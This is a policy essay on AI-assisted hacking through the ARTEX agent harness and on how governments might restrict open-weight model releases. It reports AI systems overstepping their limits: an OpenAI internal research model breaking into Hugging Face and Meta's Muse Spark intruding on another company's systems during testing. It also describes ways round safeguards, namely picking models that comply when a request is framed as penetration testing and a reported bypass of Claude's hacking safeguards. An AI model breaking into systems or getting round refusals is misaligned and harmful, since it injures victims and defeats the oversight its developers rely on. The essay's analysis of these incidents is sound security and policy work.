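Many of the autumn's attacks involved ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out a break-in, from the first scan of the target to the theft of data. The program does not include a model. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, reports that a developer published ARTEX in July and that attackers were using it by August. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

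Withdrawing a popular harness is about as ineffective as withdrawing model weights. ARTEX's developer, who said the harness was for authorised security testing, withdrew it on 8 October, but by then other people had copied it and a commercial version was on sale. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.

ARTEX works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and other models. In the attackers' copies of ARTEX that analysts examined, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI says this is because the models are capable, cost little and don't refuse when the user describes the work as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission).

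This is good evidence that attackers choose open-weight models, but they may not be downloading the weights. DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models, and the alert describes ARTEX as connecting to outside providers. Publishing the weights may still have helped these attackers, since competition between hosts keeps the price down and an attacker banned by one host can switch to another. But if DeepSeek had kept the weights private and sold access with equally weak refusals, many of these attackers might not have noticed the difference.

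On 24 November the UK government's cyber-defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post describing a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed hacking frameworks such as ARTEX, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models against the provider's rules. It didn't estimate how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resellers, so the British evidence has the same gap.

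The NCSC also found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, although future versions may be stealthier. The NCSC thinks that good ordinary security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The FBI's list of observed techniques is consistent with this view, since it includes attempts to spread through a network, which standard protective software blocked.

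The release of ARTEX, a free harness, explains the rise at least as well as the release of a stronger model. The rise began in September, just after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first open model to come close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. But ARTEX had also appeared that summer, and its users mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models.

On 5 December the FBI warned about a wider set of attacks in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", on the Trump administration's orders.) The FBI said attackers had used AI since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, but it named no model, culprit or victim. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the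 American cyber-defence agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The problem is therefore widespread, but neither agency has said what part open weights play in it.

### State hackers and open-weight models

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military-intelligence group APT28. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands, then ran them on the victim's computer. It accessed the model through a service hosted by Hugging Face, so the attackers didn't need to run the model themselves. Publishing the weights mattered because it allowed a company other than Alibaba to offer the model.

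The evidence from the largest state campaign of 2026 is less clear. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group had broken into government, aerospace, defence, energy and other organisations since September. Most targets kept the group out, but it sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours.

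Storm-0940 also broke into ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, and used credentials stolen from its backup service to reach its customers. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the group reached more than 2,250 customer systems, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. On 11 October alone there were over 111,000 failed attempts, which would take 38 minutes at that rate. Nearly 98 per cent of the activity ran into account lockouts. An ordinary script could try passwords that fast, so the model was probably more useful for deciding what to do after a login worked.

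Greig doesn't name the model. Storm-0940 could have run DeepSeek on its own machines, paid for DeepSeek's service or used a stolen Claude account. The FBI's findings make a Chinese model likely, but they cover many kinds of attacker.

| Case | Attackers | Model | Did they run the weights themselves? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Probably APT28 (Russia) | Qwen2.5-Coder | No, another company hosted it |
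| Software for a relay network | APT27 (linked to China) | Gemini | No |
| Xanthorox | Sellers of a criminal toolkit | Gemini and other commercial products | No, despite the advertising |
| Attack on a two-factor login | Criminals | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | Unknown |
| ARTEX copies that analysts examined | Various | Mostly DeepSeek Flash | Unknown |
| ConnectWise campaign | Storm-0940 (aligned with China) | Not named | Unknown |

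The pattern in the last column partly reflects what investigators can see. Google can look up how a hacker used Gemini, but it can't see a model running in a military building in Pyongyang. In the two-factor case, Google had only the attack code. It concluded with high confidence that a model had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Code like that doesn't reveal whether the model was open or closed. A careful state unit would also delete the notes, which might leave no sign of AI. So the lack of confirmed cases of state hackers running the weights themselves is only weak evidence that they don't.

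### Working out who attacked

Investigators identify attackers from their tools and habits, the computers they use, the data they take and who would want it, but each clue is weak. Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with ones from Microsoft's own investigations. ConnectWise's chief executive said only that "it appears" a China state-aligned group was responsible, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026). China's foreign ministry had earlier denied any knowledge of other ARTEX attacks.

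The FBI's December warning explains that IP addresses can mislead because attackers often rent cloud machines, so an address used in an attack last month may now belong to a harmless business. Attackers can also fake the labels their software uses to identify itself.

Running a model privately removes another clue, the provider's records. When a state group uses a hosted model, the provider has a record of the group's prompts, account details and working hours. When the group runs its own copy, those records are only on its own machines.

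Shared tools make habits less informative as well. Suppose investigators start out 20 per cent sure that state A carried out a break-in, and then find a tool that A uses in half its attacks. If everyone else uses it in only 2 per cent of theirs, the chance that A did it rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 86%.

If the tool is a free download that everyone else uses in 40 per cent of attacks, the same discovery gives only

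(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.40) ≈ 24%.

The numbers are invented, but ARTEX has moved real investigations in this direction because criminals and state groups now use the same harness, often with the same models.

Hosted models don't make attribution easy either. A stolen key leads investigators to the customer it was stolen from, and a reseller mixes many people's requests together. Private use can also be discovered. Someone learned which models the attackers' ARTEX copies were using, and careless attackers left hundreds of control panels where anyone could find them.

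### How a mistake could spread

During a naval standoff between the United States and China, a criminal gang seeking a ransom could break into an American power company using the ARTEX harness and a DeepSeek model. Investigators might recognise both from the Storm-0940 campaign and conclude that Beijing was preparing to cut the power. If Washington then disabled a Chinese military network to prevent this, Beijing, which had no part in the break-in, would see an unprovoked attack and have to decide how to respond.

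Two features of AI-assisted attacks make this more likely. An attacker can gain control of a system within hours, while reliable attribution may take weeks, so officials could face a decision before they know who is responsible. A gang can also attack many targets at once, which used to suggest that a state was responsible. However, governments have put up with ambiguous break-ins for decades and rarely answered with force. They can usually wait for better evidence, so the danger is mostly in a crisis, when waiting looks risky.

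The United States experienced some of this confusion in November 2026. Within six days, Microsoft 365 went down, the aviation authority stopped flights nationwide for hours, customers of large banks had trouble with their accounts, and some of the National Security Agency's internal systems failed during maintenance. The FBI published its ARTEX alert on the second day. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX or to a cyberattack. During the same period, however, hackers did put malicious code into websites belonging to at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Zoom. Officials would have found it much harder to tell the accidents from the attack if they had been expecting a war.

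An AI agent may break into a system without a person directing it. In July 2026 an agent broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models. If that model had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the evidence would have pointed to an American company with government contracts, and it would have been hard to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

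### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct what the intruder had done, list the traces that would reveal it elsewhere, and identify the passwords and keys it had obtained. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the models refused requests containing real attack commands and code because their safeguards classified the evidence as an attempted attack.

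The team then finished the analysis by running Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was only weeks old, on its own machines, so nothing sensitive had to leave the company. Commey notes that Hugging Face didn't name the services that refused, although Brookings identifies the models as Claude.

This is the clearest recorded case of open weights helping a defender. It supports the argument for release because the responders got a model that would do the work without first persuading a provider that they were the victims.

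This is still one unusual case. Hugging Face's staff run large models professionally, so a hospital in the same position might not have managed it. Nobody tested how long the work would have taken with an older open model, or with a closed one whose provider had switched off the filters. We also can't tell from this incident whether publishing weights makes break-ins more or less common, because the model behind this one was neither open nor on sale.

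Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model on their own machines for work that hosted models reject. Commey points out that such a model needn't be public, since a developer could supply a private copy to a power company or a national response team. A provider could also offer an emergency mode that lifts its filters for a responder it has already identified, for one incident, in an isolated workspace with logs that can't be secretly altered. Either would have helped Hugging Face, but both must be arranged before a break-in, and small organisations seldom do this. Both also let a company or its government decide who counts as a defender, which may not suit a ministry in a rival state.

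### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can also use models to find flaws before attackers do, and here the finding has gone much better than the fixing. Project Glasswing, with its more than 10,000 discoveries, is the main example. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is

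217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%.

The true share of flaws fixed may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But even if maintainers had fixed ten times as many flaws as the ledger shows, more than half would still be open.

A model can run thousands of searches for flaws in parallel. When it finds one, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and publish it, and then every user has to install it. If a project receives 100 good reports a month and can handle 30, its backlog grows by 70 a month, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes it grow faster.

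A long backlog is more dangerous when attackers have similar models. Suppose an attacker has just a 1 in 1,000 chance of independently finding any particular one of those 4,866 flaws. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁶⁶ ≈ 99%.

Many of the flaws would be of little use to an attacker, though, and turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate step from finding it.

Some projects keep up much better. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems at once, The Record reports.

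Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, works on the middle of this chain, checking and ranking reports before passing them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. This could spare maintainers a lot of false or duplicate reports, but Gold Eagle can't write fixes for an unpaid volunteer or install them at a water company. Intake and ranking had begun by July, according to Commey, but no figures for fixes had been published.

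In early November, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. That is consistent with the rise in attacks the NCSC reported three weeks later, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses. The NCSC had earlier predicted roughly this, forecasting that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes. Withholding a leading model mainly protects people against attacks on newly discovered flaws, and does little to stop attackers from using a cheap public model to try old flaws on neglected servers.

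NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders also can't simply copy attackers' methods. An attacker loses very little if its agent crashes a target's server, but a hospital may lose access to its patient records if its defensive agent crashes one of its own. The FBI nevertheless thinks people are now too slow, and wants organisations to let software cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet reliable enough. He is judging AI as a whole, and the balance for open weights alone could be different.

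### Data that would show which side gains

To count the break-ins that open weights add, investigators would have to record whether each attacker ran the weights itself, rented an open model from a host, paid the developer for access, or used stolen or resold access to a closed model. They would also have to judge what the attacker would have done without open weights. Suppose attackers ran the weights themselves in 400 of 1,000 AI-assisted break-ins, and in nine out of ten of those they could easily have switched to resold access. Open weights would then account for about 40 extra break-ins.

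Defenders' gains need the same treatment but are harder to see, because an attack that never happens leaves no record. Besides the repair dates and refusal rates on Commey's list, incident responders could report which model they used and how long they took to contain each break-in. The most important measure is how much of the improvement came from having the weights, since a vetted hosted model might have done as well.

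Each open-weight release is a natural test of whether publishing a model favours attackers or defenders. GLM-5.3 made it easier to build new browser attacks but probably did little to help with guessing passwords. If publishing it favoured attackers, new browser attacks should have risen faster than password attacks after August 2026. If it favoured defenders, browser flaws should have been fixed sooner, especially in projects that used the model. One release would prove little, because a new harness or a big police operation can distort the figures, but open-weight developers publish often enough to allow comparison across several releases.

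Some of the data already exists. Whoever examined the attackers' copies of ARTEX could probably tell how many sent requests to DeepSeek's service and how many to a machine the attackers controlled. The FBI has published the models' names but not these counts.

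## Whether law can stop weights from being published

A government can order a company on its territory not to publish a model, and the company will probably obey. An order after publication achieves much less, because the files are already on other people's machines, many of them abroad. The United States has changed its policy on weights several times since 2024 but has never restricted their open publication. China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, proposed export controls in October 2026 that could give its government a say before some releases.

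### American policy since 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, measure how far open models trail closed ones, set thresholds for action, and keep the option of restricting access. It acknowledged that this plan had a weakness, because evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had built or released a model that posed it.

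The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went further. As Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, it required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. A model counted as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

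For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, a bit over a third of the threshold.

The rule exempted published weights, so open models of any size needed no licence. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The control would therefore have loosened each time somebody published a better open model, since there is little point in guarding weights when foreigners can download stronger ones.

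Hardly anyone had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* gives 15 May 2025 as the start date for most of its requirements, and the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Companies need no licence either way, but if the rule still exists, an administration could start enforcing it faster than it could write a new one.

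In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, publicly opposed export controls on open-weight models. He said policymakers had been debating a ban only a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### Before and after publication

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules on exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. They exempt software and technology already published, which roughly means available to the public without limits on passing it on.

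Suppose a Californian company plans to publish a model's weights on Friday. Until then, giving them to a foreign national probably counts as an export, even if that person is an engineer in the next room, and the Commerce Department can send the company a letter requiring a licence. Once the weights are public, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no longer cover them, so a student can send a copy to Beijing without an export licence.

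Friday is the hard case because the company could argue that posting the weights immediately removes them from the regulations, so it never exported anything controlled. The Commerce Department could answer that its letter already required a licence for any release to foreigners. The government could remove the doubt by narrowing the exemption for published material, as it has for some encryption software and for computer files that machines use to make gun parts.

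Whether weights legally count as published may also depend on the model's licence. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) cautioned that many open-weight models would fall outside the diffusion rule "depending on the terms of their license". Weights under a permissive licence such as MIT should qualify as published, but weights under a licence that forbids redistribution might not.

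Even if a government extended its rules to published weights, it would have trouble enforcing them. If 10,000 people download a model before the government orders them to delete it, and 99.9 per cent comply, ten people still have it, and any of them can upload it again.

### The order against Anthropic

The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied export law to models whose weights had never left the company. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown cites reports that another American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26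 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 1 July both models were available again.

Lawyers doubt that Commerce had the authority to issue the order. It cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, though the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review argues that using a hosted model isn't an export at all, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress when the order came out, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

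Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can distil a hosted model, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the EAR. On 23 June, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada sued over the order. A court may never have to settle the dispute, since access to the models has been restored.

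The Commerce Department would have a stronger case against an American company that planned to publish its weights. According to Harvard Law Review, access to a model's weights, unlike access to its answers, probably counts as a release of technology. A letter like the one Anthropic received could therefore stop Meta or Amazon from publishing a model's weights if it arrived in time, but it would not bind a Chinese developer such as Z.ai.

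### Whether weights are speech

An American developer who received such a letter would probably invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. The best-known case is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm. The State Department refused permission for both his paper and his source code. According to an essay in Lawfare, a district court held that the code, like the paper, was speech, and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, and the government relaxed its encryption rules, so the case set no binding precedent.

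The same essay argues that developers have no general right to distribute weights, because nobody reads a model to understand an idea, as a programmer could read Bernstein's code. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, so publication conveys information to at least some people. Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. A rule against publishing models that help make pathogens might pass that test, but a rule against publishing any model above a certain size probably wouldn't.

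A February 2026 ruling suggests that judges will look at the facts of each case. Defense Distributed had fought New Jersey for eight years over the right to share designs for 3D-printed guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the appeal judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company hadn't shown that its own code was expressive. An AI developer might likewise have to show that its model's weights, which can be several trillion numbers, are expressive.

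*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classifies limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which American courts dislike. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. Courts developed such protections for film censorship in the 1960s. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. Under those rules, a regulator would have a few weeks to test a model and would then have to defend its findings before a judge, perhaps with classified evidence.

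Publication elsewhere can also end a case before the courts decide it. In 1979 a judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. If a court barred a developer from publishing a model's weights and a foreign laboratory then released an equivalent model, the government would have much the same reason to drop its case.

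### Where a government can still intervene

Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The main candidates are the developer before release, the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that run the models, the chips, and government purchases.

Only a model's developer can completely prevent its release. But the United States can stop only its own developers, and the leading open models are Chinese. Export controls would also be a clumsy way to stop a release. Just Security points out that they would force developers to check each user's identity, which would destroy open access, and that they would do little about misuse in the United States.

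A government can order a hosting site to take files down. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for banning models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy thinks enforcement is more practical than critics assume because most people get weights from a few companies that American law can reach, such as Hugging Face. Critics reply that weights spread around the world within minutes of release. The largest models take longer, about three and a half hours for Kimi K3 at a gigabit per second, but people can still download them well before any court could act.

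If a country made its hosting sites remove a model's weights, people could still get the files elsewhere. China has its own hosting sites. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Sites would also have to recognise altered copies, and a simple digital fingerprint no longer matches once someone fine-tunes the model.

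MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to bans on guns and child pornography, which reduce the trade without ending it. The comparison seems fair for ordinary companies, and probably for casual misusers who won't search the dark web, but it is poor for a foreign intelligence service, which can download the files from a server in another country. MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem.

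Cloud companies matter more for large models, because most people use these on rented machines or through a hosting company. NTIA therefore expects legal takedowns to work better on large or heavily used models. An American ban could stop American clouds from selling access to a given model. A customer who rents bare machines and installs a renamed copy would be harder to catch, though the provider would know who was paying for so many accelerators. This control is weaker for smaller models, because a criminal gang could buy the chips to run one.

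Chip controls can affect only a foreign developer's next model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that American controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still built highly competitive open models, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. How firmly the United States will enforce the controls is also uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) expects a course somewhere between trading them away in deals with China and enforcing them robustly.

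Government purchasing is legally the easiest point of control, because a government can decide what it buys without restricting anyone's speech. In June 2025 leaders of the House China committee proposed barring federal agencies from using AI made in countries the United States treats as foreign adversaries, according to *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

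Bans on government agencies using a rival's models protect the agencies from hidden flaws and from dependence on the rival's developers, but they don't remove copies from anyone else's computer. Their scope is also awkward to define. An official would have to decide, for instance, whether DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama counts as DeepSeek technology.

### The attempt to restrict Chinese models

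By July 2026 Kratsios, who accused Moonshot of distillation, had turned against at least some open-weight developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought it almost certain that the administration would add some Chinese companies to the list. Uren also cited a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months.

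Neither of Bessent's threats, the Entity List and sanctions, fits the problem very well. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu, which publishes as Z.ai, is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, but it still released GLM-5.3. Sanctions can also restrict imports, but the main sanctions statute doesn't let the president block "informational materials", an exemption Congress wrote to protect things like foreign books and films. A company that wanted to keep using Kimi could argue that published weights qualify.

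Uren opposes an outright ban because Chinese open models fill a gap left by American laboratories, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. But Uren also doubted that Beijing would tolerate the release of increasingly capable models with easily removed safeguards, and suspected that the supply of strong open models was ending. In November, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models appear to be excluded from the government's pre-release safety review. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far, because opposing a ban is reasonable but exempting open models from testing isn't. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test, so it makes little sense for version 1.2 to avoid review merely because Meta plans to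 publish the weights.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the exclusion still applies. In a lawsuit over access to the review's records, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The most detailed proposals came on 20 November, when the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairs cited Huawei as a warning, because its cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

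The report makes twelve recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers.

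These recommendations have no legal force, and the parts that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't allege that the companies broke any law. But a ban on using their models in federal contract work could affect much more than the government, because so many American companies sell to it. A contractor might drop Qwen everywhere to avoid having to prove that it kept the model out of its federal projects.

The investigation also found that such a rule would be hard to follow. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and substantially used 25 Chinese model families. It could move most uses to other models almost immediately, but replacing a model embedded in a larger system might take six months. The committees want an "AI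 bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can see what they are running. The list would help honest suppliers comply, but a supplier that lied about its base model might be hard to catch.

Even if Congress adopted all twelve recommendations, Moonshot could still publish K3's successor, and anyone outside the affected American organisations could use it.

### China's draft export controls

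A Chinese law could stop Moonshot from publishing its weights. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 entries, 23 of them on AI. Of the 40, 14 would prohibit exports and 26 would restrict them, so that companies could export only with permission. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Few models that a commercial laboratory would publish will probably fall into that group.

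The restricted group could matter more for open weights. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying overseas any models that contain restricted technology. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't apply to the copies of K3 and GLM-5.3 now in circulation. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

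If the final rules treat uploading weights to a foreign site as an export, even a simplified licence would let Beijing refuse permission for a new model before anyone downloaded it. Beijing would then have the power over Chinese developers that Washington would need to stop these releases. Since China's official policy is to promote open source, officials might approve nearly everything and hold back an occasional model with unusual hacking ability.

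The Chinese draft controls the transfer of the technology itself and excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, whereas the US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic required a licence for using a model through the company's own service. The Chinese approach is closer to traditional export law, and it would let Chinese companies keep selling hosted access abroad even if they couldn't publish the weights.

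China's revised export-control catalogue was still a draft in late October, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. K3.1 Pro's weights came out after that date, so the interim rule has not ended major releases. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

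### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing a model, but it imposes duties on any developer, wherever it is based, that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, even for free. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's fairly strict interpretation of "open source", a licence that requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses doesn't qualify, so Kimi K3 probably can't claim the exemption.

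The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American diffusion rule's threshold. Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well above it. DeepSeek's R1 is probably below. The model it was built on, V3, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

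or about a third of the threshold. Efficient training can therefore keep a strong model out of the stricter category, although the Commission can still place it there because of what it can do.

A developer in the stricter category must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and then assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For open weights, most of this has to happen before release. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless afterwards, and the developer may never hear about an incident on somebody else's machine.

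These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though that would come too late for weights already published. A Chinese laboratory with no office or customers in Europe might ignore a fine. The Commission would then have to rely on pressuring the sites and cloud companies that distribute the laboratory's models.

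The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that publishes a model for everyone still has to meet its duties under the Act, because such a model isn't exclusively military. A European army that downloads the same weights and builds a targeting system from them is exempt, and so is an arms maker that sells such a system only to armies. The EU can therefore require a developer to test whether its model helps people make pathogens or attack power grids, but the Act puts no limit on the weapons that armed forces build with that model.

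## Whether rival governments can agree and check compliance

No two governments have agreed to limit the publication of model weights. Governments have agreed on some related matters, mostly that people should stay in command of weapons, and in autumn 2026 the United States and China began to set up a channel for AI emergencies. A deal on weights could build on that channel. It would be unusual for arms control because a breach would be public but irreversible.

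### What states have signed

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its "call to action". At the same event, the United States presented its own declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. States that endorse it commit to reviewing new weapons for legality, putting senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, testing their systems, and keeping the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

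Support for the REAIM texts then shrank. About 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at Seoul in September 2024, but China attended without endorsing it. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed that summit's text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants responsible limits but fears limiting itself while its adversaries don't.

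The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers AI in general. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

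| Text | Date | Supporters | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| US-led declaration on military AI | 2023 | More than 50 states | Yes | No |
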